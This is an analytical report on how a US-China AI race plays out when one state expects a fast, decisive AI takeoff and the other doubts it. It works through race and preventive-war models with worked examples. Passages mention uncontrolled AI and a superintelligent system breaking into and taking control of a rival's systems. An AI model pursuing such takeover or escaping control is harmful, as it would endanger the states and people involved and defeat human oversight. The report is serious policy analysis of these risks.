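# When Rival AI Powers Disagree About How Fast AI Will Take Off

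## Two beliefs about how fast AI will advance

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and people in both countries disagree about how it will develop. Some expect AI to take over the research that produces better AI. They think progress would then speed up so sharply that the first state to reach that point could impose its will on every other. Others expect AI to be very useful but to change economies and armies only as fast as firms, ministries and generals learn to use it.

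Nobody can yet show which expectation is right, but governments have to spend money, guard secrets and make threats based on one, the other or a mixture of the two. When two rivals have different expectations, one may not believe there is a decisive advantage to be won, whereas in an ordinary arms race both sides want the same thing. This report calls a state that expects AI to advance fast and give the winner a decisive advantage a "believer", and a state that does not a "doubter", without implying that either is right.

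### AGI, takeoff and the feedback loop

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, but definitions differ on where the threshold lies. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) sets it at the range and skill of a well-educated adult, measured with the test batteries psychologists use on people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), from the research organization RAND, sets it at doing most economically valuable work at or above human level. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey cited in the RAND report, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and of 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labor.

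Superintelligence is AI far more capable than AGI. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), requires that it at least reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who have ten years to work on a single problem.

Takeoff is the period when AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. A takeoff of months is fast and one of many years is slow, though writers use these words differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "fast" for takeoffs lasting minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines the terms by economic growth. In his "slow" takeoff, output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. Someone who expects a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense may therefore still expect the fastest economic change in history.

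People who expect AI to advance quickly usually cite recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965, in a passage quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). He reasoned that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

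"Unquestionably" is too strong, because AI progress keeps accelerating only if the feedback from better algorithms is strong enough. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that better algorithms affect later research. Directly, past discoveries make new ones easier to find or, in most industries, harder. Indirectly, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more of the research. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by one percent. Let *a* be the elasticity for the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of discovery, *b* for their effect on AI capability, and *c* for the effect of capability on the rate of discovery. If the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed, progress keeps accelerating only when *a* + *b* × *c* exceeds 1.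 With invented values of 0.4 for *a*, 0.8 for *b* and 0.5 for *c*, the sum is 0.8, and growth slows as the easy discoveries run out. If *c* is 0.9 instead, the sum is 1.12, and growth keeps accelerating. The paper's rough calculation puts the real feedback loop still below the threshold but getting stronger.

A government can accept that AI speeds up AI research and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that if each new generation of AI takes some minimum time to build, capabilities can grow faster than exponentially without heading to infinity on a finite date. Simulations in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) show that even feedback too weak to sustain itself can bring milestones forward.

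Most doubters hold some form of the diffusion view, that AI's effects will come gradually, as firms, armies and agencies adopt it. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They use "normal" to include technologies with major effects, such as electricity and the internet. Electricity is the favorite precedent because productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories first adopted it.

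### What each belief predicts

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, illustrates the world the believer expects. As co-author Scott Alexander summarizes it in *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, AI passes the human level around the middle of the year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. On that schedule, a rival about eight months behind would have roughly human-level AI when the leader had superintelligence. Much of the change might also happen inside a few laboratories before any product reached the market, so outsiders might see little of it.

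Those who doubt that AI will advance quickly expect institutions to limit how soon its benefits arrive, as they do in medicine. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) uses this example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because regulators require them and untested drugs can harm people. The paper focuses on how to make the trials faster. If the paper is right, a country that reforms its trials may gain more from AI than the country with the most capable model. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding similarly argues that in past technological revolutions, the states that gained power were those that spread a technology through the whole economy, whether or not they had pioneered it. On this view, an eight-month lead in the laboratory would matter fairly little.

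### When, how fast, and how decisive

Public debate tends to conflate three claims: that AGI will arrive soon, that AI will improve quickly afterwards, and that a lead in AI will give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to impose its will on every rival, including nuclear powers. A believer's position depends on all three, while a doubter can accept that AGI will arrive soon and still reject the other two.

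Many people expect AGI soon but don't expect a fast takeoff. Sarma and colleagues describe the view that a decade or more separates AI that can fully automate research from superintelligence, because ideas get harder to find or because chips and data run short. A fast takeoff also doesn't determine which power ends up in control. *From AGI to ASI* stresses that even a superintelligence would face physical and mathematical limits. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) adds that a system good enough to break into a rival's system still needs time to take control of it, and the rival can use that time to resist. Against a nuclear power, the leader would have to neutralize missiles and submarines as well as computers. Whether it could do so is the question with the least evidence on either side, and a great deal of policy depends on the answer. *Against racing to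 AGI* (2025) argues that losing a race to AGI "loses much of its anticipated horror" if the winner gets no decisive advantage.

Two governments can agree on when AGI is likely to arrive but differ widely on the chance that it brings a decisive lead. Suppose both put the chance of AGI within ten years at 80 percent. The first gives a fast takeoff a 50 percent chance if AGI arrives, and a decisive lead a 50 percent chance if the takeoff is fast. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 20 percent chance that all three happen (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). The second government puts the two conditional probabilities at 25 percent and 10 percent, which gives 2 percent overall. The belief gap is the difference between the two results, 18 percentage points.

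Published forecasts seldom cover the whole chain. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That is a bold forecast about automated research, but it doesn't address what a rival with nuclear weapons and a slightly older model would have to fear.

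### Who believes, and who is ahead

With two states and two beliefs there are four pairings, which the table sets out with a first guess at what each would bring.

| The leader | The laggard | First guess |
|---|---|---|
| believes | believes | A race for one prize, or a bargain to stop it |
| doubts | doubts | Ordinary competition over markets, adoption and weapons |
| believes | doubts | The leader pulls away, and the laggard reacts late or never |
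| doubts | believes | The laggard hurries, or tries to stop a leader that sees no race |

The two mixed pairings, in which only one state expects AI to take off fast, differ because the same belief leads leaders and laggards to act differently. A leader that expects a fast takeoff thinks it is winning and worries about theft, sabotage and being overtaken. A laggard that expects one thinks it is losing something it may never get back, so it has reason to steal, bargain or strike. A leader that doubts a fast takeoff may guard its models carelessly and sell its rival good chips, since it sees an export business where the laggard sees a route to global dominance.

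The size of the lead matters even when both sides believe in a fast takeoff. In the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the frontrunner and the laggard have different thresholds for pausing, and the temptation to cut corners on safety is greatest when they are nearly level. Under some conditions, both would prefer a joint pause to a race, but each keeps going for fear of pausing alone.

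Real states move between these pairings. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) reported "scant indication" that Washington or Beijing feared a surprise from the other's AGI, which puts both among the doubters. By September 2026, Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, described the United States as running sprints and China as running a marathon, with the Americans ahead. Opinion inside each country is more mixed than this image suggests, since it implies that only the leader believes AI will advance fast.

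### Secrets and disagreements

A belief gap can have two different causes. The first is that one side knows something the other does not. Companies hold most of the best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research, and little of it becomes public. Salvaggio reports that when METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work, Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. A government with access to such evidence could reasonably hold a different view from one without it.

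In other cases both sides have the same facts and read them differently. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often come to very different conclusions about AGI. Anthropic and the diffusion camp are an example. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic grants that its models are much better at running a well-specified experiment than at choosing which experiment is worth running, but it argues that most progress in AI is incremental and that judgment may be one more skill that models acquire late. Kapoor and colleagues look at much the same unevenness and see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended research. It isn't clear that more data of the kind already available would change either view.

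Game theorists usually assume that players have a common prior, meaning they start with the same probabilities and differ only in the information they have received. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with a common prior cannot hold different probabilities for an event once those probabilities are common knowledge. If rival governments had a common prior, an honest and credible conversation would end their disagreement about how fast AI will advance.

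Suppose a secret laboratory test gives a result that is four times as likely if a fast, decisive takeoff is coming as it is otherwise. Two governments both start out giving such a takeoff a 20 percent chance, and only the leader sees the result. The leader's odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so its estimate becomes 50 percent while its rival's stays at 20. If the leader can prove what it saw, the rival moves to 50 percent as well. But if the rival had started at 2 percent, the same proof would raise its estimate to about 7.5 percent. The gap between the two governments would then grow from 18 percentage points to more than 42, even though both had learned the same fact and reasoned correctly.

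Rivals can also disagree about each other. The race model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) first assumes that both players agree on how safely each would build AGI, then lets each believe its own safeguards are better than the other's. This increases each side's incentive to go first by the size of the catastrophe it fears multiplied by the difference it sees between the two sets of safeguards. At most one side can be right about that difference, and the disagreement doesn't depend on secret information.

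### Beliefs about beliefs

A second-order belief is what one side thinks the other side believes. It can change how a laggard responds to a leader even if neither side's own view of the technology changes. For example, a doubting leader might build an enormous data center to sell AI services abroad. The laggard will see a commercial rival if it thinks the leader is a doubter, but if it thinks the leader is a believer, it will see a bid for superintelligence and may plan to sabotage a project that does not exist.

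How much a power hurries also depends on what it thinks its rival believes. A power that expects AI to advance fast has time to test its systems if it thinks its rival doubts this. If it thinks its rival agrees, it may skip the tests, even if it is wrong about the rival. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the United States has no urgent need to race if China is not planning to build AGI rapidly.

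### Three questions for the evidence

*Against racing to AGI* uses "racing" to mean letting the goal of reaching AGI before others drive one's decisions about AI. A doubter can spend heavily on AI without racing in this sense, so a large budget alone does not show whether the believer is racing alone. In race models, "preemption" means deploying a technology early so that the rival cannot deploy it first, not an attack.

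Preventive action is war or sabotage meant to stop a rival from gaining power later. A side that doubts AI will advance quickly seems to have little reason to take such action against a side that believes it will, unless the doubter fears what the believer might do by mistake.

If a state warns its rival that AGI is near, the warning may sound like a trick to make the rival slow down or overspend. A costly signal, an action that a state would not take unless it believed its own warning, is more convincing. But the rival may accept that the sender is sincere and still think it is mistaken.

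No single kind of evidence answers all these questions. Formal models can show what follows from given beliefs, but not whether any government holds them. Wargames show how experienced people reason under pressure, but the results depend heavily on the set-up. In exercises that RAND ran in 2024, recommendations varied dramatically with how participants defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. Historical cases involve real governments with real stakes, but no earlier weapon was expected to design its own successor. Budgets are harder to fake than official documents, which record what a state wants others to hear. The exchanges between Washington and Beijing reveal much more about how listeners reacted to a warning in public than about what they privately thought of it. Measurements of AI progress can help show which belief is right, but they can bring the two governments closer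 to agreement only if both accept what is being measured.

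## Race models: does the state that expects takeoff race alone?

Game theorists have modelled AI races for more than a decade, nearly always with two sides that want the prize equally. If only one side expects the prize to be decisive, it sometimes races alone. In other cases the side that doubts this follows, and it may even start the race if it sees little danger. These models leave out attacks on a rival, so each side chooses only how fast to go and how much care to take.

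### The RAND model

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries choosing between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into safety. They choose once, without seeing each other's choice, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first. That country receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives *B*, its gain from adopting AGI after its rival has built it. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost *c* for the added danger, which includes misuse, AI that nobody controls and conflict between great powers.

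At equal speeds, each country has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. A country that does the same expects 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*, while a country that accelerates expects (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Subtracting the first from the second shows that accelerating pays when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

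The left side is the increase in the country's chance of winning, multiplied by how much better winning is than losing, and the right side is the danger.

Now suppose the rival accelerates. The country expects 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* if it accelerates too and *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* if it does not. The danger *c* is the same either way, so accelerating is better whenever *A* is larger than *B*.

If the gain from accelerating exceeds the danger, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each accelerates regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if they stayed at the baseline. If the danger exceeds the gain, they are in a coordination game, where mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable and each country does what it expects the other to do.

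Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and perceive the benefits and risks in the same way. They list "differing perceptions" as a topic for future work, noting that countries might read the same information differently, which would change their payoffs and choices.

### Giving each side its own beliefs

To let the countries disagree, we need only give each its own estimate of *A* − *B*. The calculations below are not from the RAND study and use invented numbers. A believer thinks the first mover takes nearly everything, so it puts *A* far above *B*. A doubter who holds the diffusion view expects to do well by adopting what its rival has built, so it puts *B* close to *A*.

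Let *x* be 0.3, so that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, and let *c* be 10. A believer with an *A* − *B* of 100 gains 20 by accelerating (0.2 × 100), which is twice the danger, so it races. A doubter with an *A* − *B* of 20 gains only 4, which is less than the danger, so it would hold back if its rival did. But the believer exposes both countries to the danger anyway, and the doubter still gains 4 by matching it, so the doubter races too.

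So far, the only downside of accelerating has been the shared danger, but a country also has to pay for chips, power stations and researchers who could have done something else. If this private cost is 6 for each country, the doubter would lose 2 by following, so it stays out. The believer still gains 4, so it races alone. With these numbers, the believer races alone whenever the private cost is between 4 and 10. Below 4 the doubter follows, and above 10 the believer no longer wants to start. A doubter who thinks second place is better than first would stay out even if accelerating were free. Abraham and colleagues consider such a second-mover advantage plausible.

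The doubter can also start the race. People who don't expect superintelligence tend not to fear it much either, so a doubter may see both a small prize and a small danger. Suppose a worried believer has an *A* − *B* of 100 but puts the danger at 25. It would gain only 20 by accelerating, less than the danger, so it would hold back if its rival did. A doubter with an *A* − *B* of 20 and a *c* of 1 gains 4 for a danger of 1, so it accelerates whatever the believer does. The believer then faces the danger either way, so it gains 20 by following. The table gives each side's net gain in the three cases.

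| Case | Believer starts | Believer follows | Doubter starts | Doubter follows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both put the danger at 10 | 10 | 20 | −6 | 4 | The believer starts, the doubter follows |
| The same, with a private cost of 6 | 4 | 14 | −12 | −2 | The believer races alone |
| The believer puts the danger at 25, the doubter at 1 | −5 | 20 | 3 | 4 | The doubter starts, the believer follows |

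Ignoring private costs, a country starts a race when the danger it sees divided by the prize it sees is less than 0.5 − *x*. In the third case the cutoff is 0.2, and the ratio is 0.25 for the believer and 0.05 for the doubter, so only the doubter starts a race. Predicting whether a government will race therefore requires knowing how dangerous it thinks the technology is, as well as its view of takeoff.

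States can also disagree about their chances of winning. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 paper, gives an example in which an agreement holds unless one side believes it has about 3-to-1 odds of winning the race by defecting. The example assumes at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a fairly modest bonus for winning. Two overconfident governments could each believe they had such odds, though at most one would be right.

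### Expecting AGI soon or late

Abraham and colleagues also analyze a version with many rounds, each with the same chance that AGI arrives. Until then, the countries earn ordinary returns on the AI they have. If each country sticks to one pace, mutual restraint is stable when the net gain from starting a race, multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, is smaller than the extra ordinary return from the baseline pace.

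For the first believer in the table, the net gain is 10. If it gives AGI a 10 percent chance per round, which is odds of 1 to 9, it holds back only if it earns at least 1.1 more per round at the baseline than by rushing. If it gives AGI a 50 percent chance, it has to earn at least 10 more, so restraint is much harder for a country that thinks AGI is close.

The doubter's net gain from starting is −6. With a 10 percent chance of AGI per round, it will still accelerate if rushing earns it more than about 0.67 extra per round in ordinary returns. With a 1 percent chance, 0.06 is enough, because the danger from AGI is also further away. A doubter may therefore build as fast as a believer just for the ordinary returns.

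### What each side expects the other to do

In the single-round game, the doubter races because it can work out that the believer will. If it mistakes the believer for another doubter, it may keep to the baseline because it expects its rival to do the same. The believer then races alone, at least until the doubter notices, even though no private cost keeps the doubter out.

A doubter that quickly notices the believer accelerating may prevent the race altogether. In the first row of the table, the believer gains 10 if it races alone. But if the doubter notices and catches up, the believer's chance of winning returns to 50 percent while the danger remains, which leaves the believer 10 worse off than if neither had accelerated. A believer that expects this reaction should hold back, since this doubter would not start a race itself. *Against racing to AGI* makes a similar objection to treating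 the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, which is that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too.

Such restraint depends on each side seeing what the other does. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this with two firms, which they note could also be states. Each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. The further the leading technology has advanced, the greater the risk of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the profit from a further advance, the race ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

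Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops, in a setting where each firm would stop at once if the other did. When trust is low, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms can either stop immediately or race to disaster, and at high levels two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A doubter who sees no danger would look much like the crazy type to a worried believer. The doubter would be acting sensibly given its own beliefs, but the believer would have just as little reason to stop first.

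### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

The doubter in the RAND model follows because one accelerating country already creates all the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption, and that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. Edward Roussel and colleagues, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume instead that the risk depends on how careful the winner was. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses to make its systems safe and still wins has none. By joining the race, a doubter would reduce the chance that the careful side wins.

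In this model, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, each state loses *C*. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same *W*, but their formulas also work when the values differ. Suppose two states are equally capable and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels that Roussel and colleagues illustrate. The believer thinks the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), and the doubter thinks winning matters little (*W* = 0.2). The believer races even against a pausing rival if *C* is below 1.59, or about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. The doubter pauses even against a racing rival once *C* reaches 0.97. If *C* is between these two values, the believer races and the doubter pauses, even though racing has no private cost.

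The doubter knows that pausing cuts its chance of winning to about 18 percent. It pauses anyway because racing would make a catastrophe more likely for a prize it doesn't much want. If *C* is below 0.97, the doubter follows its rival into the race, as it did in the RAND model.

Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the source of the danger. One racer may be enough to provoke a war through hurried development, but if the danger is that the winner will lose control of its system, it matters a good deal who wins and how careful they were. Roussel and colleagues treat *C* as an objective fact that both states know. They only conjecture that differing views of the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, and access to information about the other side's view, would affect whether a moratorium is rational.

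### When both are close to deploying AGI

The finance researcher David Tan looks at a later stage in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he revised in May 2026. Two states are close to AGI, and each has to decide whether to deploy it before the other does. The leader pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AI is safe, and the two states divide its value *V*, with a share *S* for the follower and the rest for the leader. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

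- leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The term (1 − π)*D* is the same in both lines, so the catastrophe cancels out when a state compares leading with following, however terrible it is. Leading is better once *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π), which Tan calls the preemption threshold. Deployment becomes worthwhile in itself, counting the risk, at a second threshold, (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls the range between the two the "suicide region" because states there deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

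With *I* = 10, π = 0.5, *S* = 0 and *D* = 100, the thresholds are 20 and 120. If the AI is worth 60, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower expects to lose 50, so each state would rather lead than follow. If *D* is 1,000 instead, the second threshold rises to 1,020 and the first stays at 20.

The danger cancels out only because Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys at the same risk. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same argument for a general audience and adds that Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe. But if one of them doubts a fast takeoff, it may not be about to deploy anything. Tan writes that a leader can return to ordinary cost-benefit reasoning if monitoring shows that its rival cannot deploy for a long time. A rival that can deploy but sees no hurry would give the leader much the same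 freedom until it changed its mind.

Tan gives both states the same *S*, but the formula here also works with a different value for each. A believer expects the follower to get nothing. Suppose a doubter expects the follower to get 40 percent, because it thinks a follower can adopt the technology later. With *I* = 10 and π = 0.5, the preemption threshold is 20 for the believer and 100 for the doubter. A believer who knows the doubter's threshold can wait until the value is just below 100 instead of deploying at 20. If *D* is 100, waiting cuts its expected loss from 50 to about 10. If *D* is only 50, deployment becomes worthwhile in itself at 70, so the believer can wait until then and still go first. Waiting also leaves more time for safety research, which raises π, but a higher π lowers the doubter's threshold.

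All of this is lost if the believer mistakes the doubter for another believer, because the believer will then deploy at 20. The doubter might reasonably want its rival to know about its doubts, though it would need a way to convince the rival that they are real.

Tan proposes, among other remedies, a treaty that guarantees the follower a share of the prize. With the numbers above and a *D* of 100, a share of about 45 percent would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two states together. The doubter already behaves as if the treaty had promised it 40 percent.

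Disagreement about the size of the catastrophe has no such effect. Each state uses its own estimate of *D* to compare leading with following, and that estimate cancels out whether or not its rival shares it. Tan therefore expects that even a serious accident would not slow the race if it only raised both sides' estimates of *D*. The size of a risk does matter when it falls only on the party that takes it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which a player who cuts corners risks only its own payoff. If players can choose only between always being safe and always being unsafe, safety is the only equilibrium when that risk exceeds about 92 percent, and unsafe development is the only one when it is below about 52 percent. Between those levels, both are stable.

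Tan himself lets the two states disagree only about how safe each would be. This disagreement creates an extra incentive to lead, equal to *D* times the gap between the two values of π, which he calls the "saviour premium". If *D* = 100 and a state puts its own π at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.45, the preemption threshold halves from 20 to 10. If it puts the rival's at 0.4, the threshold falls to zero, and the state would rather lead than follow however little the AI is worth. The premium grows with *D*, so it gives the states most afraid of a catastrophe the strongest reason to hurry, and gives a doubter who sees little danger hardly any.

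### Knowing how far ahead the rival is

Beliefs about takeoff also affect how a state responds to news of its rival's progress. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assume that the first true AI will be very powerful, so every team in their model is a believer. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is its probability of avoiding a disaster. The higher the "enmity" between teams, the worse it is to lose, and at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

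Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if both know everything, because a leader that knows its rival is close behind takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead.

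When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The model gives both teams the same enmity, but only the laggard's matters here, because the leader lowers its safety just far enough that the laggard gains nothing by undercutting it. A laggard that doubts AGI will be decisive has less to fear from losing, so its enmity is in effect lower. If the lead is 0.3 and the laggard's enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If the laggard's enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40 percent. For a given small lead, then, the leader has to cut more corners when the laggard believes AGI will be decisive, whatever the leader itself believes.

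Laggards don't always put this much pressure on the leader. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technology races between states, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, so the better performer is no longer certain to win. A parameter they call decisiveness sets how much a given lead raises the chance of winning. By their formula, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1 and an 88 percent chance at a decisiveness of 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises the chance of winning more.

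Luck also changes the effect of information. If capabilities are public, a laggard tends to give up when it is far behind and to cut corners when it is close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness makes the race safer than secrecy does when decisiveness is below about 6, because the first effect is stronger. Above that level, openness makes the race more dangerous. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s, when Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they did not have. American planners thought the United States was behind and built quickly. By 1961, when they learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

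Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states which expect rapid progress probably also think the race is decisive. If so, a believer and a doubter could disagree about whether to publish what their laboratories can do, because the doubter would expect openness to calm the race and the believer would expect it to intensify the race. In the model, however, both states know how decisive the race is, so they agree about it. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave private beliefs about decisiveness to future work, but they note that a state might cut corners because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive, even if it does not believe this itself.

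### A missing model

No published model of an AI race appears to include two states that start from different probabilities of a fast takeoff, know that they disagree and see no reason to change their minds. Some models come close. In *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022), two companies separately investigate whether a technology such as a self-driving car is feasible, and the first to commit to it earns more. They can reach different conclusions, but only because they have seen different evidence. The players in *The Disagreement Dividend* (2023) do disagree about how promising a technology is, but they are partners, not rivals. Their disagreement can raise their joint output because each works harder on the technology it believes in.

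This distinction affects how long a believer can race alone. If two states share a common prior, a doubter that sees its rival accelerate should suspect that the rival has learned something, and should raise its own estimate of a fast takeoff. If the two states began with different probabilities, the doubter can look at the same data centers, conclude that its rival is wasting money and carry on as before. The calculations above with separate values of *A* − *B*, *W* and *S* all assume that neither side learns from the other in this way, so they probably make racing alone look easier than it is.

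## Models of preventive war: does the other side attack or ignore it?

In the race models, a state that fears losing can only go faster. A real state could also attack its rival's data centers, or start a wider war, before the rival's lead becomes decisive. Political scientists have a well-developed theory of such preventive wars, but most of it assumes that both sides agree about how power is shifting.

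### Why states fight although war is costly

War is destructive, so both sides would do better to settle for its likely outcome without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates this with two players who have to split $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each a 50 percent chance of winning the $100. Fighting is worth $30 to each player (0.5 × 100 − 20), so both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

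One reason they might fail to agree is that each has private information and a motive to misrepresent it. If both players feel sure of winning, the fight seems worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. Sharing their information would correct the mistake, but states gain by bluffing or hiding their strength. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence but could not easily correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and explaining the war plan might have ruined it.

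War can also break out when neither side is mistaken about anything, because a state that is growing stronger cannot commit to being generous later. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and each values next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's, so owning it forever is worth 10. The declining state has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today but only a 30 percent chance from next year, and a war would reduce its payoff by 1. Fighting now is worth 4 to it (0.5 × 10 − 1). Fighting next year would be worth 2 (0.3 × 10 − 1), so the rising state could then impose terms that leave the declining state only 2, which is worth 1.8 today. Even if the rising state gave up everything for the first year, waiting would be worth only 2.8 (1 + 1.8), so the declining state attacks.

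The numbers here are invented, but the model is Fearon's. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, *c* is the cost of war to the declining state and δ is the weight on next year's benefits, the declining state attacks when

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

Fearon stresses that a declining state can attack without expecting an invasion, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. A state behind in AI might likewise attack because it expects worse terms on trade or territory, even if it is sure that the leader would never invade. The rising state can sometimes prevent the attack by limiting its strength or giving some of it away.

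Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism explains preventive wars, surprise attacks and wars over strategic territory. Let *B* be the total value of what two states are dividing, now and in the future. Let *M*₁(*t*) and *M*₂(*t*) be what each could secure for itself by fighting at time *t*. If state 1 is getting stronger, bargaining breaks down when

δ*M*₁(*t* + 1) − *M*₁(*t*) > *B* − [*M*₁(*t*) + *M*₂(*t*)].

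The left side is the growth in state 1's power over one period, and the right side is the total value the two states would save by not fighting. The states fight when the left side is larger.

For states that care about the future almost as much as the present, the condition for a preventive war becomes Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in state 1's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that a war would destroy. If a war would destroy 20 percent of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points would cause one. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, because Δ cannot exceed 1. A full nuclear exchange would probably destroy more than half of anything the United States and China might fight over. In this model, then, a preventive attack makes sense only to a government that expects to keep the war limited.

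### Whether disagreement alone can cause a war

In these commitment models, both states see the shift in power coming and agree on its size. A state that expects a fast AI takeoff and a rival that doubts it disagree about whether such a shift is coming or how large it will be, and game theorists dispute whether such a disagreement can cause a war by itself.

Smith and Stam (2006) defend a model in which two nations start with different priors about which of them would win a war fought to a decisive end. These divergent beliefs are one of the model's basic causes of war. Fearon had set such cases aside. He accepted that analysts with the same facts might reach different conclusions because the world is complex, but he considered this a limit on their rationality.

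Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that two rational states with a common prior cannot go to war just because both are optimistic. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to bet, each pays a small fee and the higher number wins. A naive player accepts with a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob accepts only with a 4 or more, Alice cannot win with a 4, so she should refuse. Bob reasons the same way. Once both refuse with a 4, a 5 cannot win either, and then a 6 can only tie, so neither player ever bets. By the same logic, a general who learns that the enemy is also willing to fight should become less confident.

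Fey and Ramsay's theorem requires a common prior and a war that both sides know is about to happen. Either side must also be able to choose a settlement at the last moment. The result still holds if leaders ignore bad news or fail to notice things, or if their priors differ in ways that have equivalent effects. Fey and Ramsay concede that other differences in priors may lead to war.

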